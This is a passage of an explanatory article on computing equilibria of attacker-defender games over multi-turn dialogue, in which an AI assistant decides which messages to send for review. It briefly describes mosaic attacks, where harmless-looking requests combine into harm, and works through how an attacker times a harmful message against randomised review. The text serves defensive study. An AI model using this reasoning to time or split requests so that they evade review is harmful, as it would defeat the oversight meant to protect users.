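# Computing equilibria of attacker-defender games over multi-turn dialogue with imperfect information

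## What is an attacker-defender dialogue game, and what counts as solving it?

An attacker-defender dialogue game is a mathematical model of a conversation in which an attacker tries to bring about harm and a defender tries to prevent it without knowing everything relevant to its choices. In current research, the defender is usually an AI assistant, and the attacker is a person or program that writes to it. The model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It is an extensive-form game, which represents play as a tree of moves with payoffs at the leaves. Solving the game means finding a strategy, usually a randomised one, that minimises the worst damage an opponent can do.

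The model covers whole conversations because an attacker can spread a harmful purpose over several messages. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, study what they call mosaic attacks, in which each request looks innocent but the answers add up to something harmful. A defender who judges each message alone can find nothing wrong at any turn and still lose. The mathematics is much older than language models. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should allocate a limited number of inspections across a fixed series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The one-review game, a two-turn example small enough to solve by hand, derives from his problem.

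### The parts of the game

Suppose a bank lets its support assistant change the phone number on an account. A user, who may be the account's owner or a thief, first asks which details the bank needs to do this, and the assistant either lists them or demands a one-time code. The user then asks for the change, and the assistant either makes it or refuses.

The players are the user and the assistant, and a turn is one message and its reply. Game theorists add a pseudo-player, chance, which moves with fixed probabilities. Here chance moves first and determines whether the user is an owner or a thief. This is the user's type, a fact about one player that the other does not observe. A history is the sequence of moves so far, including chance moves and moves that some player cannot see, for instance "thief; asks for the details; assistant lists them; asks for the change". Each complete history ends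 at a leaf of the game tree, and each leaf has a payoff, stated here as the defender's loss, which is zero if the thief gets nothing and the amount stolen otherwise. The attacker tries to maximize the expected loss. The game is zero-sum when the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss. If a bank also loses by turning away its own customers, the game is no longer zero-sum, and several guarantees of zero-sum theory fail.

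When the assistant reads the first message, it cannot tell whether the history began with "thief" or "owner". These two histories form an information set, a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (Waugh and Bagnell, 2018) defines a strategy so that a player must use the same probabilities at every history in an information set. The assistant therefore cannot demand a code only from thieves, but it can demand one from everyone who sends that message, or from a random share of them.

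La Malfa and colleagues set up their dialogue game this way. The conversation lasts a fixed number of turns. At each turn, the attacker picks a prompt from a finite list, and the defender picks a response from another finite list, which includes a refusal. The attacker knows its own type and sees the whole conversation. The defender sees only the output of an "observation map", which may be the full conversation, the latest prompt alone, or the latest prompt with a running summary. Two histories that produce the same observation fall into the same information set, so the defender's information sets are larger when it sees less of the conversation.

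Imperfect information can come from hidden moves as well as hidden types. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) represents conversations between two language models as an extensive-form game. A player's move is an instruction from a finite list, such as the tone in which to write. The model's wording varies from run to run, so the paper treats it as a chance move. Both players read every message, but neither sees the other's instructions, which they can at best guess from the text.

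Gemp and colleagues also require each player to know its own past instructions. This ensures perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets its past moves or observations. At the second message, the bank's assistant must still know whether it listed the details or demanded a code, so an assistant that reads only the latest message lacks perfect recall.

A complete deterministic plan names one move for every information set a player might reach. Players can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a single random draw, made before play, among complete plans. A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each move at each information set, and the player draws afresh on reaching it. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent under perfect recall, meaning that for any mixed strategy there is a behavioural one that reaches every point of the tree with the same probability.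 Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 13*, treats this theorem as a central result about extensive-form games, in part because of what it implies for the existence of equilibria. Behavioural strategies are also more compact. A player with ten information sets and two moves at each has 1,024 complete plans, but ten probabilities are enough to describe a behavioural strategy. La Malfa and colleagues still use mixed strategies because some of their defenders lack perfect recall, so the equivalence may fail.

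### The one-review game

A malicious user sends an assistant two messages and makes exactly one of them harmful. The assistant can send only one message to a reviewer, who stops it if it is harmful. It must decide about each message as it arrives, without knowing which of the two is the harmful one. A harmful message that escapes review costs the defender 1 at turn 1 and 2 at turn 2. (A benign user causes no loss whatever the assistant does, so the game leaves benign users out.)

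In the tree, the attacker moves first: it strikes at turn 1, or it waits and strikes at turn 2. The defender's first information set contains both histories. If the defender reviews message 1, it has nothing left to decide. If it lets message 1 pass, it reaches a second information set at turn 2, again with two histories in it, since the harm may already have happened or may be arriving now. No later turn remains for which to save the review, so the defender might as well use it. The attacker has no choice at turn 2 either, because a user who has waited must strike then. Each side is left with two plans worth considering, and the defender's losses are these:

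| | Attacker strikes at turn 1 | Attacker strikes at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender reviews message 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Defender saves the review for message 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker moves before the defender, but the table can treat their choices as simultaneous because the defender learns nothing from the attacker's move before making its own. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) draws the tree in the opposite order, with the inspector moving first and the inspectee not informed of that move, but the game is the same.

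### Best responses, equilibrium and value

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. In the one-review game, best responses form a cycle. If the defender always reviews message 1, the attacker's best response is to wait. If the attacker always waits, the defender's best response is to save the review. If the defender always saves it, the attacker's best response is to attack immediately, and the defender's best response to that is to review message 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. No pair of deterministic strategies in this game is a Nash equilibrium.

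The defender can break this circle by randomising. Let p be the probability that the defender reviews message 1. An attack at turn 1 succeeds if the defender has saved the review, so the expected loss is 1 − p. A later attack succeeds if the defender has already used the review, so the expected loss is 2p. The attacker will choose whichever loss is larger, so the defender chooses p to make the larger one as small as possible. As p rises, the loss from an early attack falls and the loss from a late one rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 1 − p = 2p gives p = 1/3, and the expected loss is then 2/3 whatever the attacker does.

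We can find the attacker's best strategy the same way. Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes at turn 1. The defender's expected loss is 2(1 − q) if it reviews message 1 and q if it saves the review. The defender will choose the smaller, so the attacker does best by making them equal, at q = 2/3. The expected loss is then 2/3, which matches the loss that the defender can guarantee. This number is the value of the game, which is both the smallest expected loss that the defender can guarantee and the largest that the attacker can force.

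Every deterministic defence does worse, because an attacker who knows the rule can strike at a message it leaves unreviewed. Against such an attacker, a defender who always reviews message 1 loses 2, one who always saves the review for message 2 loses 1 (1.5 times the value of the game), and one who never uses the review loses 2. The randomising defender could publish its probability of 1/3 without increasing its loss, as long as the result of the draw for this conversation stays secret until the attacker has committed itself.

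The attacker strikes twice as often at message 1, where success is worth less, because in equilibrium each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between its options. With probability 2/3 the defender reviews the turn where success is worth more, and the attacker has to strike at message 1 often enough that it is still worthwhile for the defender to review it.

It is no accident that the two calculations meet at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans. Write x for a mixed strategy of the defender, y for a mixed strategy of the attacker, and L(x, y) for the expected loss. The minimax theorem is the equation

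min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y).

On the left, the defender shows its strategy first and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker shows its strategy first. Going first can never help, so in any game the left side is at least as large as the right. By the theorem, going first does no harm either when both players can randomise, so the two sides are equal. This result depends on randomising. With deterministic plans only, a defender who goes first in the one-review game loses 1, while an attacker who goes first gets 0 because the defender reviews the right message. With mixed strategies, both sides equal 2/3.

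La Malfa and colleagues prove in a few lines that their dialogue game has a value. The numbers of turns, prompts, responses and malicious types are all finite, so each player has finitely many complete plans. The outcomes can therefore be arranged in a table with the defender's plans along one side and the attacker's along the other. This table would be far too large to write down, but it is finite, so von Neumann's theorem applies. Since they count a loss of 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a safe one, the value is the probability of harm when both sides play optimally. It exists whether the attacker picks its own malicious type, as in their main analysis, or chance draws the type from known probabilities. The proof relies on limiting the number and length of messages, because some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value.

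The same structure appears in dialogues without any harmful request. *Game of Thought* (2026) treats a question-and-answer search for a hidden item as a zero-sum extensive-form game in which the questioner's payoff falls as the exchange gets longer. Its equilibrium is the solution of a bilinear saddle-point problem. "Bilinear" means that the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. At a saddle point, the expected payoff is at a minimum with respect to one player's probabilities and at a maximum with respect to the other's.

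A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all yield the same value. Gemp and colleagues note that they are also interchangeable, meaning that a defender's strategy from one equilibrium remains optimal against an attacker's strategy from another. The defender therefore does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing. If the payoffs are not zero-sum, the defender may have to.

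An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may do poorly against a weak opponent. If an attacker always strikes at turn 1, a defender who reviews message 1 with probability 1/3 loses 2/3. A defender who had noticed the habit would always review message 1 and lose nothing. But that defence is deterministic, and it would lose 2 as soon as the attacker changed its habit.

### When a solution is only approximate

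Computers rarely find the exact equilibrium of a large game, so researchers measure how far off a strategy is by its exploitability, the amount by which its worst-case result falls short of the game's value. Suppose the defender in the one-review game tosses a fair coin to decide whether to review message 1. The expected loss is 1/2 from an early strike and 1 from a late one, so the worst case is a loss of 1. The game's value is a loss of 2/3, so the exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The coin toss is no better in the worst case than always saving the review.

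Computing exploitability requires the game's value, which is unknown until the game is solved. The saddle-point gap avoids this problem by using a strategy for each side. It is the defender strategy's worst-case loss minus the loss that the attacker strategy guarantees. Suppose the attacker also tosses a coin. The defender's expected loss is then 1 if it reviews message 1 and 1/2 if it saves the review, so the attacker guarantees a loss of at least 1/2. The defender strategy's worst-case loss is 1, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. From these two numbers alone, we can conclude that the value lies between 1/2 and 1, and hence that the defender's exploitability is at most 1/2. It is in fact 1/3, and the attacker's own shortfall of 1/6 makes up the rest of the gap. The gap is zero exactly when both strategies are optimal.

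Much of the literature expresses the same idea in terms of deviations. In the definition Waugh and Bagnell use, a pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. When both players toss coins, the expected loss is 3/4. The defender could lower it to 1/2 by always saving the review, and the attacker could raise it to 1 by always waiting, so each can gain 1/4 and the pair is a 1/4-Nash equilibrium. The two gains add up to the gap. Gemp and colleagues report NashConv, which also measures how much players gain by deviating from the solver's strategies.

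Both measures depend on best responses, which take more computation to find in larger trees. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in small and medium-sized games, a program can walk through the whole tree and compute exploitability exactly. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) treats lower exploitability as closeness to equilibrium. This is true of payoffs, but the strategy's probabilities may still differ considerably from those of any particular equilibrium. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores language models against computed equilibria, uses reference strategies whose exploitability is at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in each game. That is accurate enough to count a game as solved for most purposes. In the one-review game, where the largest loss is 2, it would allow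 a worst-case loss about 0.0003 above 2/3.

### Why the turns cannot be solved one at a time

Some models of attacks on language models have only one turn. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker chooses a prompt, the defender sees it and replies, and the rewards depend on that prompt and reply. The defender can work out the best reply to each prompt separately because its reply doesn't affect any later exchange. Treating each turn of a longer dialogue as a separate game would ignore how a reply can affect later turns.

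In the one-review game, a defender that considers each turn separately reviews at turn 1, because the review carries no penalty within that turn and may prevent a loss of 1. It would also review at turn 2, but it has no review left. The attacker waits until then, and the loss is 2, which is three times the value of the game and as bad as never reviewing.

The analysis so far leaves out that a review used now is unavailable later. We can account for this by including the value of the remaining play in each outcome of turn 1. If the defender reviews a harmless first message, turn 2 is unprotected, and the remaining play is worth a loss of 2. If the defender lets that message pass, the review is still available at turn 2, and the remaining play is worth 0. These two values are the table's entries for an attacker who strikes at turn 2. The table has two rows and two columns, like that of a one-turn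 game, but each row is a plan for the entire conversation.

*Instrumenting Failure* observes that in sequential games of this kind, an action's value depends on how play continues, the action also affects what the opponent can infer, and a one-shot game tests neither. The effect on inference doesn't show in the two-turn game, because an attacker who has waited must send the harmful message at turn 2 anyway. It appears when a turn is added at the start, so that the user sends three messages. There is still one harmful message and one review, and an unreviewed harmful message causes a loss of 1, 1 or 2 at turns 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

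Suppose the attacker can see whether a review has taken place, and the defender reviews the first message with probability p. Striking at once yields an expected loss of 1 − p. If the attacker waits and the defender has used its review, the attacker can strike on the last turn for a loss of 2. If the review is still available, the rest is the original one-review game, which has value 2/3. Waiting therefore yields 2p + (2/3)(1 − p). The two options are equal at p = 1/7, so the value of the game is 6/7. If the attacker cannot see reviews, the defender can reduce the expected loss to 4/5 by placing its single review on the three messages with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which makes every strike yield the same expected loss. Letting the attacker see reviews therefore raises the defender's expected loss from 4/5 to 6/7.

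Working backwards like this is valid in this game even though the defender does not know, after an unreviewed message, whether the harm has already happened. If it has, no later review can matter, so the defender does no worse by acting as if the strike were still to come. Von Stengel finds that the same reasoning applies to Dresher's inspection problem and extends it to inspectees who violate repeatedly. With repeated violations, the inspector's strategy is independent of the violations it missed only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to the reward for an undetected one.

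Few dialogues meet this kind of condition. What the defender failed to learn at one turn usually affects its choice at the next, and the solver then has to handle the whole tree with its information sets intact. The tree grows quickly. With twenty turns and ten reviews, there are 184,756 ways to place the reviews, not counting what the user might write, and a table of complete plans is larger still. Von Stengel recalls that variations on this inspection problem led him to study algorithms for extensive games, and from there to the sequence form, which describes strategies without listing complete plans.

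## How does the sequence form keep the computation manageable?

Even for a very short dialogue, a list of complete plans is too long to use. Suppose an attacker picks one of three prompts at each turn, a defender picks one of two responses, and the conversation ends after two turns. The defender sees everything both sides write. At turn 1 it has three information sets, one for each possible prompt. At turn 2 it has 18, one for each combination of first prompt, first response and second prompt. A complete plan specifies a response at all 21, so the defender has 2^21 = 2,097,152 plans. An attacker with a single objective has seven information sets and 3^7 = 2,187 plans. A table of losses like the one for the one-review game would need about 4.6 billion entries, although only 36 different conversations are possible. The sequence form needs only 43 numbers to describe the defender's strategy.

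The number of plans grows so fast because a plan must specify a response to every message that might arrive, and the numbers of possible responses to each message multiply. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel illustrates this with a game in which one player sees which of ℓ moves the other has made and answers in one of two ways. As a dialogue, this is a single prompt and a single reply. The player who replies has 2^ℓ plans, which is more than a million if there are 20 possible prompts.

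Many of these plans are equivalent. If a plan answers a certain first prompt, what it would do after refusing that prompt doesn't matter. Merging plans that differ only at information sets ruled out by their own earlier moves leaves 4,096 in the two-turn example. (For each first prompt there are two responses, and then eight ways to respond to the three possible second prompts. That gives 16 combinations for each of the three first prompts, and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096.) With a third turn, about 550 billion plans remain even after merging. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) attributes this growth to parallel information sets, which are different information sets that follow the same earlier moves by the player. A dialogue has many of them, because different prompts can arrive after the same responses.

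### Sequences, weights and the treeplex

A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the way to a point in the tree. In the one-review game, the defender either reviews the message at turn 1 (R) or lets it pass (P). If it lets the message pass, it has the same choice at turn 2. Its sequences are the empty sequence ∅, R, P, PR and PP, where PR means passing message 1 and reviewing message 2.

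The attacker either strikes at turn 1 (S) or waits (W). Under the rules so far, an attacker who waits must strike at turn 2. We can let it send a second harmless message instead, because that causes no loss and so never helps the attacker. The attacker then also has five sequences: ∅, S, W, WS and WW.

A sequence-form strategy gives each sequence a weight equal to the product of the player's own move probabilities along it. Suppose the defender tosses a coin at turn 1 to decide whether to review, and tosses another at turn 2 if it still has the review. Its weights x are then x(∅) = 1, x(R) = x(P) = 1/2 and x(PR) = x(PP) = 1/4. The weights leave out the probabilities of the attacker's moves and of chance moves.

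These five numbers add up to 2.5, so they are not a probability distribution. They satisfy a different set of equations:

x(∅) = 1

x(R) + x(P) = x(∅)

x(PR) + x(PP) = x(P)

The weights must satisfy one equation for the start of the game and one for each information set. At each information set, the weights of the available moves add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. Waugh and Bagnell describe this as a flow, in which the probability mass leaving an information set equals the mass entering it. Any non-negative weights that satisfy these equations correspond to a strategy, and every strategy has weights that satisfy them.

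The set of all such weight vectors is the player's treeplex. It is convex, meaning that the average of any two points in it is also in it. In the one-review game, the defender's treeplex is a triangle with the plans R, PR and PP at its corners, and the randomised strategies make up the rest.

The same construction works for larger games. Under perfect recall, the last move of a sequence determines all the earlier ones, so a player has one sequence for each move at each information set, plus the empty one. The defender in the two-turn dialogue has 21 information sets with two responses at each, which makes 1 + 42 = 43 sequences. Its treeplex has 4,096 corners, one for each merged plan, but 22 equations in 43 non-negative unknowns describe it, so a computer can work with the equations without listing the corners.

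### Why weights make the expected loss linear

Behavioural strategies are just as compact, since 21 probabilities would describe the same defender, but their formula for the expected loss multiplies the defender's own probabilities together. In the one-review game, let p be the probability that the defender reviews message 1, and let r be the probability that it reviews message 2 if it let message 1 pass. Against an attacker who always waits and then strikes, the defender avoids a loss of 2 only by letting message 1 pass and reviewing message 2, so the expected loss is 2(1 − (1 − p)r).

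Because of this product, averaging the probabilities of two strategies does not average their expected losses. A defender who always saves the review for message 2 has p = 0 and r = 1, and loses nothing to this attacker. A defender who always reviews message 1 has p = 1 and loses 2. It never has to decide about message 2, so r can be anything, say 0. Choosing between these two plans by a coin toss gives an expected loss of 1. But averaging the probabilities gives p = r = 1/2 and an expected loss of 3/2, because the averaged defender sometimes lets both messages pass, which neither original defender does. Averaging the weights instead gives x(R) = x(P) = x(PR) = 1/2 and x(PP) = 0, and the expected loss is 1, the same as for the coin toss.

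The sequence form is a change of variables that replaces each product of a player's move probabilities with a single unknown. With y for the attacker's weights, the expected loss in the one-review game is

L(x, y) = x(PR)·y(S) + x(PP)·y(S) + 2·x(R)·y(WS) + 2·x(PP)·y(WS).

Each term contains one defender weight and one attacker weight. The expected loss is therefore bilinear in x and y. In matrix notation it is xᵀAy, where the payoff matrix A has a row for each of the defender's sequences and a column for each of the attacker's:

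| | ∅ | S | W | WS | WW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | | | | | |
| R | | 0 | | 2 | 0 |
| P | | | | | |
| PR | | 1 | | 0 | 0 |
| PP | | 1 | | 2 | 0 |

A blank entry marks a pair of sequences that does not end the game, and it counts as zero. Only four of the 25 entries are nonzero. The matrix for the two-turn dialogue has 43 rows and 22 columns, but at most 36 of its 946 entries are nonzero, one for each possible conversation, so software can leave out the zeros when storing it.

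Chance moves add no unknowns, because their probabilities are fixed and we can multiply them into the matrix entries. If one in a hundred users who write to the bank is a thief, and a certain conversation ends with the theft of $500, that leaf contributes 500 × 0.01 = 5 to its entry. Several leaves can share a pair of sequences, for instance when a chance move that neither player sees determines whether a harmful answer works. The entry is then the sum of their contributions.

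### From weights back to probabilities

A solver returns weights, but an assistant needs a probability for each move it could make. That probability is the weight of the sequence ending in the move divided by the weight of its parent sequence. With x(PR) = 1/4 and x(P) = 1/2, for example, the defender reviews message 2 with probability 1/2 after letting message 1 pass. If the parent's weight is zero, the player's own moves never lead to that information set, so any probabilities can be used there. Piliouras, Sim and colleagues (2022) state in *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* that converting weights to probabilities, or the reverse, takes polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the game.

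Dividing by the parent's weight assumes that each information set has only one parent sequence, which perfect recall guarantees. In the definition that Piliouras and colleagues use, two histories can share an information set only if the player has passed through the same earlier information sets and made the same moves there. If the assistant could not remember at turn 2 whether it had already used its review, that information set would have both R and P as parents, and the assistant would have to use the same probabilities after each. The linear flow equations cannot express this requirement.

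The same division proves Kuhn's theorem on the equivalence of mixed and behavioural strategies. A mixed strategy is a random draw among complete plans. Each plan is deterministic, so its weights are all 0 or 1, and they satisfy the flow equations. The mixed strategy's weights are averages of the plans' weights, so they satisfy the equations too, because the equations are linear. Dividing each weight by its parent's then gives a behavioural strategy with the same weights. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the defender's weight, the attacker's weight and the chance probabilities along the way, so play reaches every point with the same probability under either strategy, whatever the opponent does.

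von Stengel derives the theorem in this way, as a corollary. The practical consequence is that a defender with perfect recall gives up nothing by randomising afresh at each turn.

### The linear program

The defender wants the weights x that minimise the damage from the worst attack. This problem has a maximisation inside a minimisation, which is awkward to compute directly, but linear programming offers a way around this. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same coefficients, whose solutions bound the value of the first.

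We begin by fixing the defender's weights x. The attacker's best response is then the solution of a linear program:

maximise yᵀ(Aᵀx) subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Here Fy = f stands for the attacker's flow equations, and f is a vector with a 1 for the start of the game and zeros elsewhere. The dual has one unknown for each of these equations: v(0) for the start, and one for each of the attacker's information sets. It reads

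minimise v(0) subject to Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx.

To see that the dual bounds the attacker's program, take any v that satisfies its inequalities and any attacker strategy y. Since no weight in y is negative,

yᵀ(Aᵀx) ≤ yᵀ(Fᵀv) = (Fy)ᵀv = fᵀv = v(0).

Therefore, no attack can cause an expected loss above v(0). The smallest possible v(0) equals the expected loss from the worst attack, by the strong duality theorem of linear programming.

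The dual contains one inequality for each of the attacker's sequences. For a sequence whose last move is at information set h, the inequality requires v(h) to be at least the expected loss from conversations that end with this sequence, plus the sum of v over the information sets that the attacker may reach next. At the optimum, v(0) equals the value obtained by working backwards through the tree and choosing the attacker's best move at each information set.

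Now let the defender's weights vary. In the attacker's original program, x multiplies y, so treating both as unknown would make the problem nonlinear. In the dual, x appears only in the inequalities, and only linearly. The defender can therefore choose x and v together:

minimise v(0) subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fᵀv − Aᵀx ≥ 0,

where Ex = e stands for the defender's own flow equations. The optimal x is an equilibrium strategy for the defender, and the optimal v(0) is the value of the game. The dual of this combined program is the attacker's problem of finding the strategy that guarantees the largest loss. Strong duality makes the two optimal values equal, which proves the minimax theorem again for these games. For the two-turn dialogue, the program has 51 unknowns, 22 equations and 22 inequalities, not counting the requirement that the weights are non-negative.

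The derivation depends on the game being zero-sum and having only two players. If the attacker were maximising something other than the defender's loss, v(0) would measure the attacker's gain, and minimising it would not necessarily protect the defender. With three or more players, the expected payoff multiplies the weights of all of them, so fixing one player's weights no longer leaves a linear problem. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) keeps the sequence form for such games but has to follow a curved path of solutions towards an equilibrium.

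Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed this approach in the 1990s, and computer scientists often name the linear program after them. *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (Romanovsky, 1962; also spelled Romanovskii) had already shown how to turn a zero-sum game with perfect recall into a matrix game with linear constraints on the strategies. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers long overlooked this result.

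Koller and Megiddo's 1992 polynomial-time algorithm used sequences for only one player and complete plans for the other. Their program could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm generated as needed. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) introduced the sequence form as a general description of a game, with linear instead of exponential complexity. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman) compared the sequence form with the merged list of plans in computational experiments, and only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games.

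### Solving the one-review game

The attacker has two information sets in the one-review game, one at each turn, so the dual unknowns are v(0), v(1) and v(2). Each of the attacker's five sequences contributes one inequality:

| Attacker's sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| ∅ | v(0) ≥ v(1) |
| S (strike at turn 1) | v(1) ≥ x(PR) + x(PP) |
| W (wait) | v(1) ≥ v(2) |
| WS (wait, then strike) | v(2) ≥ 2x(R) + 2x(PP) |
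| WW (never strike) | v(2) ≥ 0 |

The defender minimises v(0) subject to these inequalities and its own three flow equations, with no weight below zero.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Moving weight from PP to PR leaves the inequality for S unchanged and relaxes the one for WS, so the best choice is x(PP) = 0, which means the defender never leaves its review unused. The flow equations then give x(PR) = x(P) = 1 − x(R). The remaining bounds are v(0) ≥ 1 − x(R) and v(0) ≥ 2x(R). The smallest v(0) that satisfies both occurs where the bounds are equal, at x(R) = 1/3.

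The solution is x(R) = 1/3, x(P) = 2/3, x(PR) = 2/3 and x(PP) = 0, with v(0) = v(1) = v(2) = 2/3, which matches the value from the two-by-two table. The defender reviews message 1 in a third of conversations and message 2 in the rest. The weight x(PR) = 2/3 is the probability of the whole sequence, passing on message 1 and then reviewing message 2. A defender who still has the review at turn 2 uses it with probability x(PR)/x(P) = 1.

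The attacker's program has the solution y(S) = 2/3, y(W) = y(WS) = 1/3 and y(WW) = 0. As before, the defender then loses 2/3 whichever message it reviews. If it never used the review, it would lose 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. No defence can reduce the loss below 2/3 against this attack, and the defender's weights guarantee that no attack can raise it above 2/3, so the saddle-point gap is zero. Standard solvers usually return both solutions, so anyone can check that the answer is optimal without trusting the solver.

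The two sequences with zero weight, PP and WW, are the ones that do worse than their alternatives. This follows from complementary slackness, a general property of linear programs. Here it means that an optimal strategy gives positive weight to a sequence only if its inequality holds with equality. For WW, the inequality is v(2) ≥ 0, but v(2) is 2/3, so the attacker never uses WW.

### How far the saving goes

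The size of the linear program is proportional to the size of the game tree, which is about as good as we could expect from a method that takes every conversation into account. But the tree itself grows exponentially with the number of turns. With three prompts and two responses, each additional turn multiplies the number of conversations by six:

| Turns | Complete conversations | Defender's information sets | Defender's sequences | Defender's complete plans |
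|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 43 | 2,097,152 |
| 3 | 216 | 129 | 259 | about 7 × 10^38 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 777 | 1,555 | about 10^234 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 4,665 | 9,331 | about 10^1404 |

Modern software can routinely solve a program with 9,331 defender weights, but no computer could list 10^1404 plans. The sequence form therefore makes a five-turn dialogue solvable, as long as each player has only a few options.

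Adding malicious objectives enlarges the computation much less than adding turns does. If the attacker in the two-turn dialogue has one of ten objectives, and only the attacker knows which, it has 211 sequences instead of 22. The defender still has 43, because it sees the same messages whichever objective the attacker has.

Longer menus make the sequence form too large to store. With ten prompts, ten responses and ten turns, there are 100^10 = 10^20 complete conversations, and the defender has slightly more sequences than that. Storing one eight-byte number for each conversation would take 800 million terabytes. An attacker who can write anything has far more than ten prompts to choose from.

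Waugh and Bagnell recount that the first programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition used off-the-shelf linear programming packages to solve simplified versions of the game. Specialised iterative methods soon replaced these packages because they need far less memory and do not require writing out the whole payoff matrix. In their basic form, however, these methods still store a number for every sequence, and the ten-turn dialogue has about 10^20 sequences.

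## How do first-order methods approximate an equilibrium?

A first-order method starts with a strategy for each player and improves both in many small steps, using only gradients of the expected loss. It works on the same problem that the linear program solves exactly:

min over x of max over y of xᵀAy,

where x ranges over the defender's treeplex and y over the attacker's. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, note that when the linear program for a large game does fit in memory, each iteration of a standard solver still takes too long, even if only modest accuracy is needed. Early work with linear programs handled games of size up to about 10^5. Limit Texas hold'em, which researchers essentially solved with an iterative method in 2015, has 10^13 decision points even after they merge the equivalent ones.

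An iteration of a first-order method takes much less computation. It multiplies the payoff matrix by each player's strategy, which takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix, and then does a short calculation at each information set. The result is approximate, but the saddle-point gap shrinks with more iterations.

### One gradient step

When the attacker's weights y are fixed, the expected loss is linear in x, and its gradient is Ay. The entry of Ay for a sequence is the expected loss from conversations that end with that sequence, weighted by the probabilities of the attacker's moves and of chance but not of the defender's own moves. The attacker's gradient is Aᵀx.

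If the attacker in the one-review game strikes at turn 1 or turn 2 with equal probability, the defender's gradient is 1 for R (review message 1), 1/2 for PR (save the review for message 2) and 3/2 for PP (never review). The entries for P and the empty sequence are 0 because no conversation ends there.

The defender should move weight towards sequences with low entries. If it moves all the way, it plays a best response, which here means always saving the review. But best responses in this game go round in a circle, so a first-order method adds a penalty for moving far from the current strategy. In mirror descent, the new strategy is the x in the treeplex that minimises

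η⟨g, x⟩ + D(x, x′),

where x′ is the current strategy, g = Ay is the gradient, ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries, η is the step size, and D measures how far x is from x′. If D is half the squared Euclidean distance, this is ordinary gradient descent followed by a projection back onto the treeplex. Waugh and Bagnell describe that projection as complicated and costly, and a different choice of D avoids it.

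### A distance that fits the treeplex

We can build D from a distance-generating function d, a strongly convex function on the strategy space. "Strongly convex" means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The distance from x′ to x is the height of d at x above its tangent at x′:

D(x, x′) = d(x) − d(x′) − ⟨∇d(x′), x − x′⟩.

For a single decision, d is usually the negative entropy, the sum of b log b over the move probabilities b. The penalised loss then has a closed-form minimiser, found by multiplying each move's probability by exp(−η × its loss) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

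The dilated entropy extends this to a treeplex. It adds up the negative entropies of all the information sets, and multiplies each by the weight of the sequence that leads there:

d(x) = Σ over information sets j of β(j) · x(parent of j) · Σ over moves a at j of b(a) log b(a).

The β(j) are positive constants. Kroer and colleagues give larger constants to earlier information sets, but the simplest version sets them all to 1.

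Multiplying by the parent's weight makes the step easy to compute. At an information set on the last turn, every term that involves the move probabilities has the parent's weight as a factor. The best probabilities therefore don't depend on how likely the defender is to reach that information set, and the exponential rule gives them directly. The solver adds the resulting minimum to the loss of the parent sequence, then repeats the calculation one turn earlier.

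Suppose the defender starts by tossing a coin at each turn against the coin-tossing attacker, with η = 1. At turn 2, reviewing has a loss of 1/2 and not reviewing has a loss of 3/2. The new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, in proportion to ½e^(−1/2) and ½e^(−3/2). The minimum at this information set is −log(½e^(−1/2) + ½e^(−3/2)) = 0.88, which is between 1/2, the loss from always reviewing, and 1, the loss from the old coin toss. At turn 1, R has a loss of 1 and P now has a loss of 0.88, so the probability of reviewing message 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.47. The new weights are x(R) = 0.47, x(P) = 0.53, x(PR) = 0.39 and x(PP) = 0.14.

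Each step therefore needs only one backward pass over the information sets. Waugh and Bagnell observe that when the starting point is uniform play, this pass is an ordinary best-response calculation with a soft maximum in place of the maximum.

### From regret to the saddle-point gap

Repeating these steps doesn't necessarily bring the strategies themselves to equilibrium, but it does bring their averages there. The reason involves regret, which compares what a player got over T rounds with what its best fixed strategy would have got against the same opponent moves:

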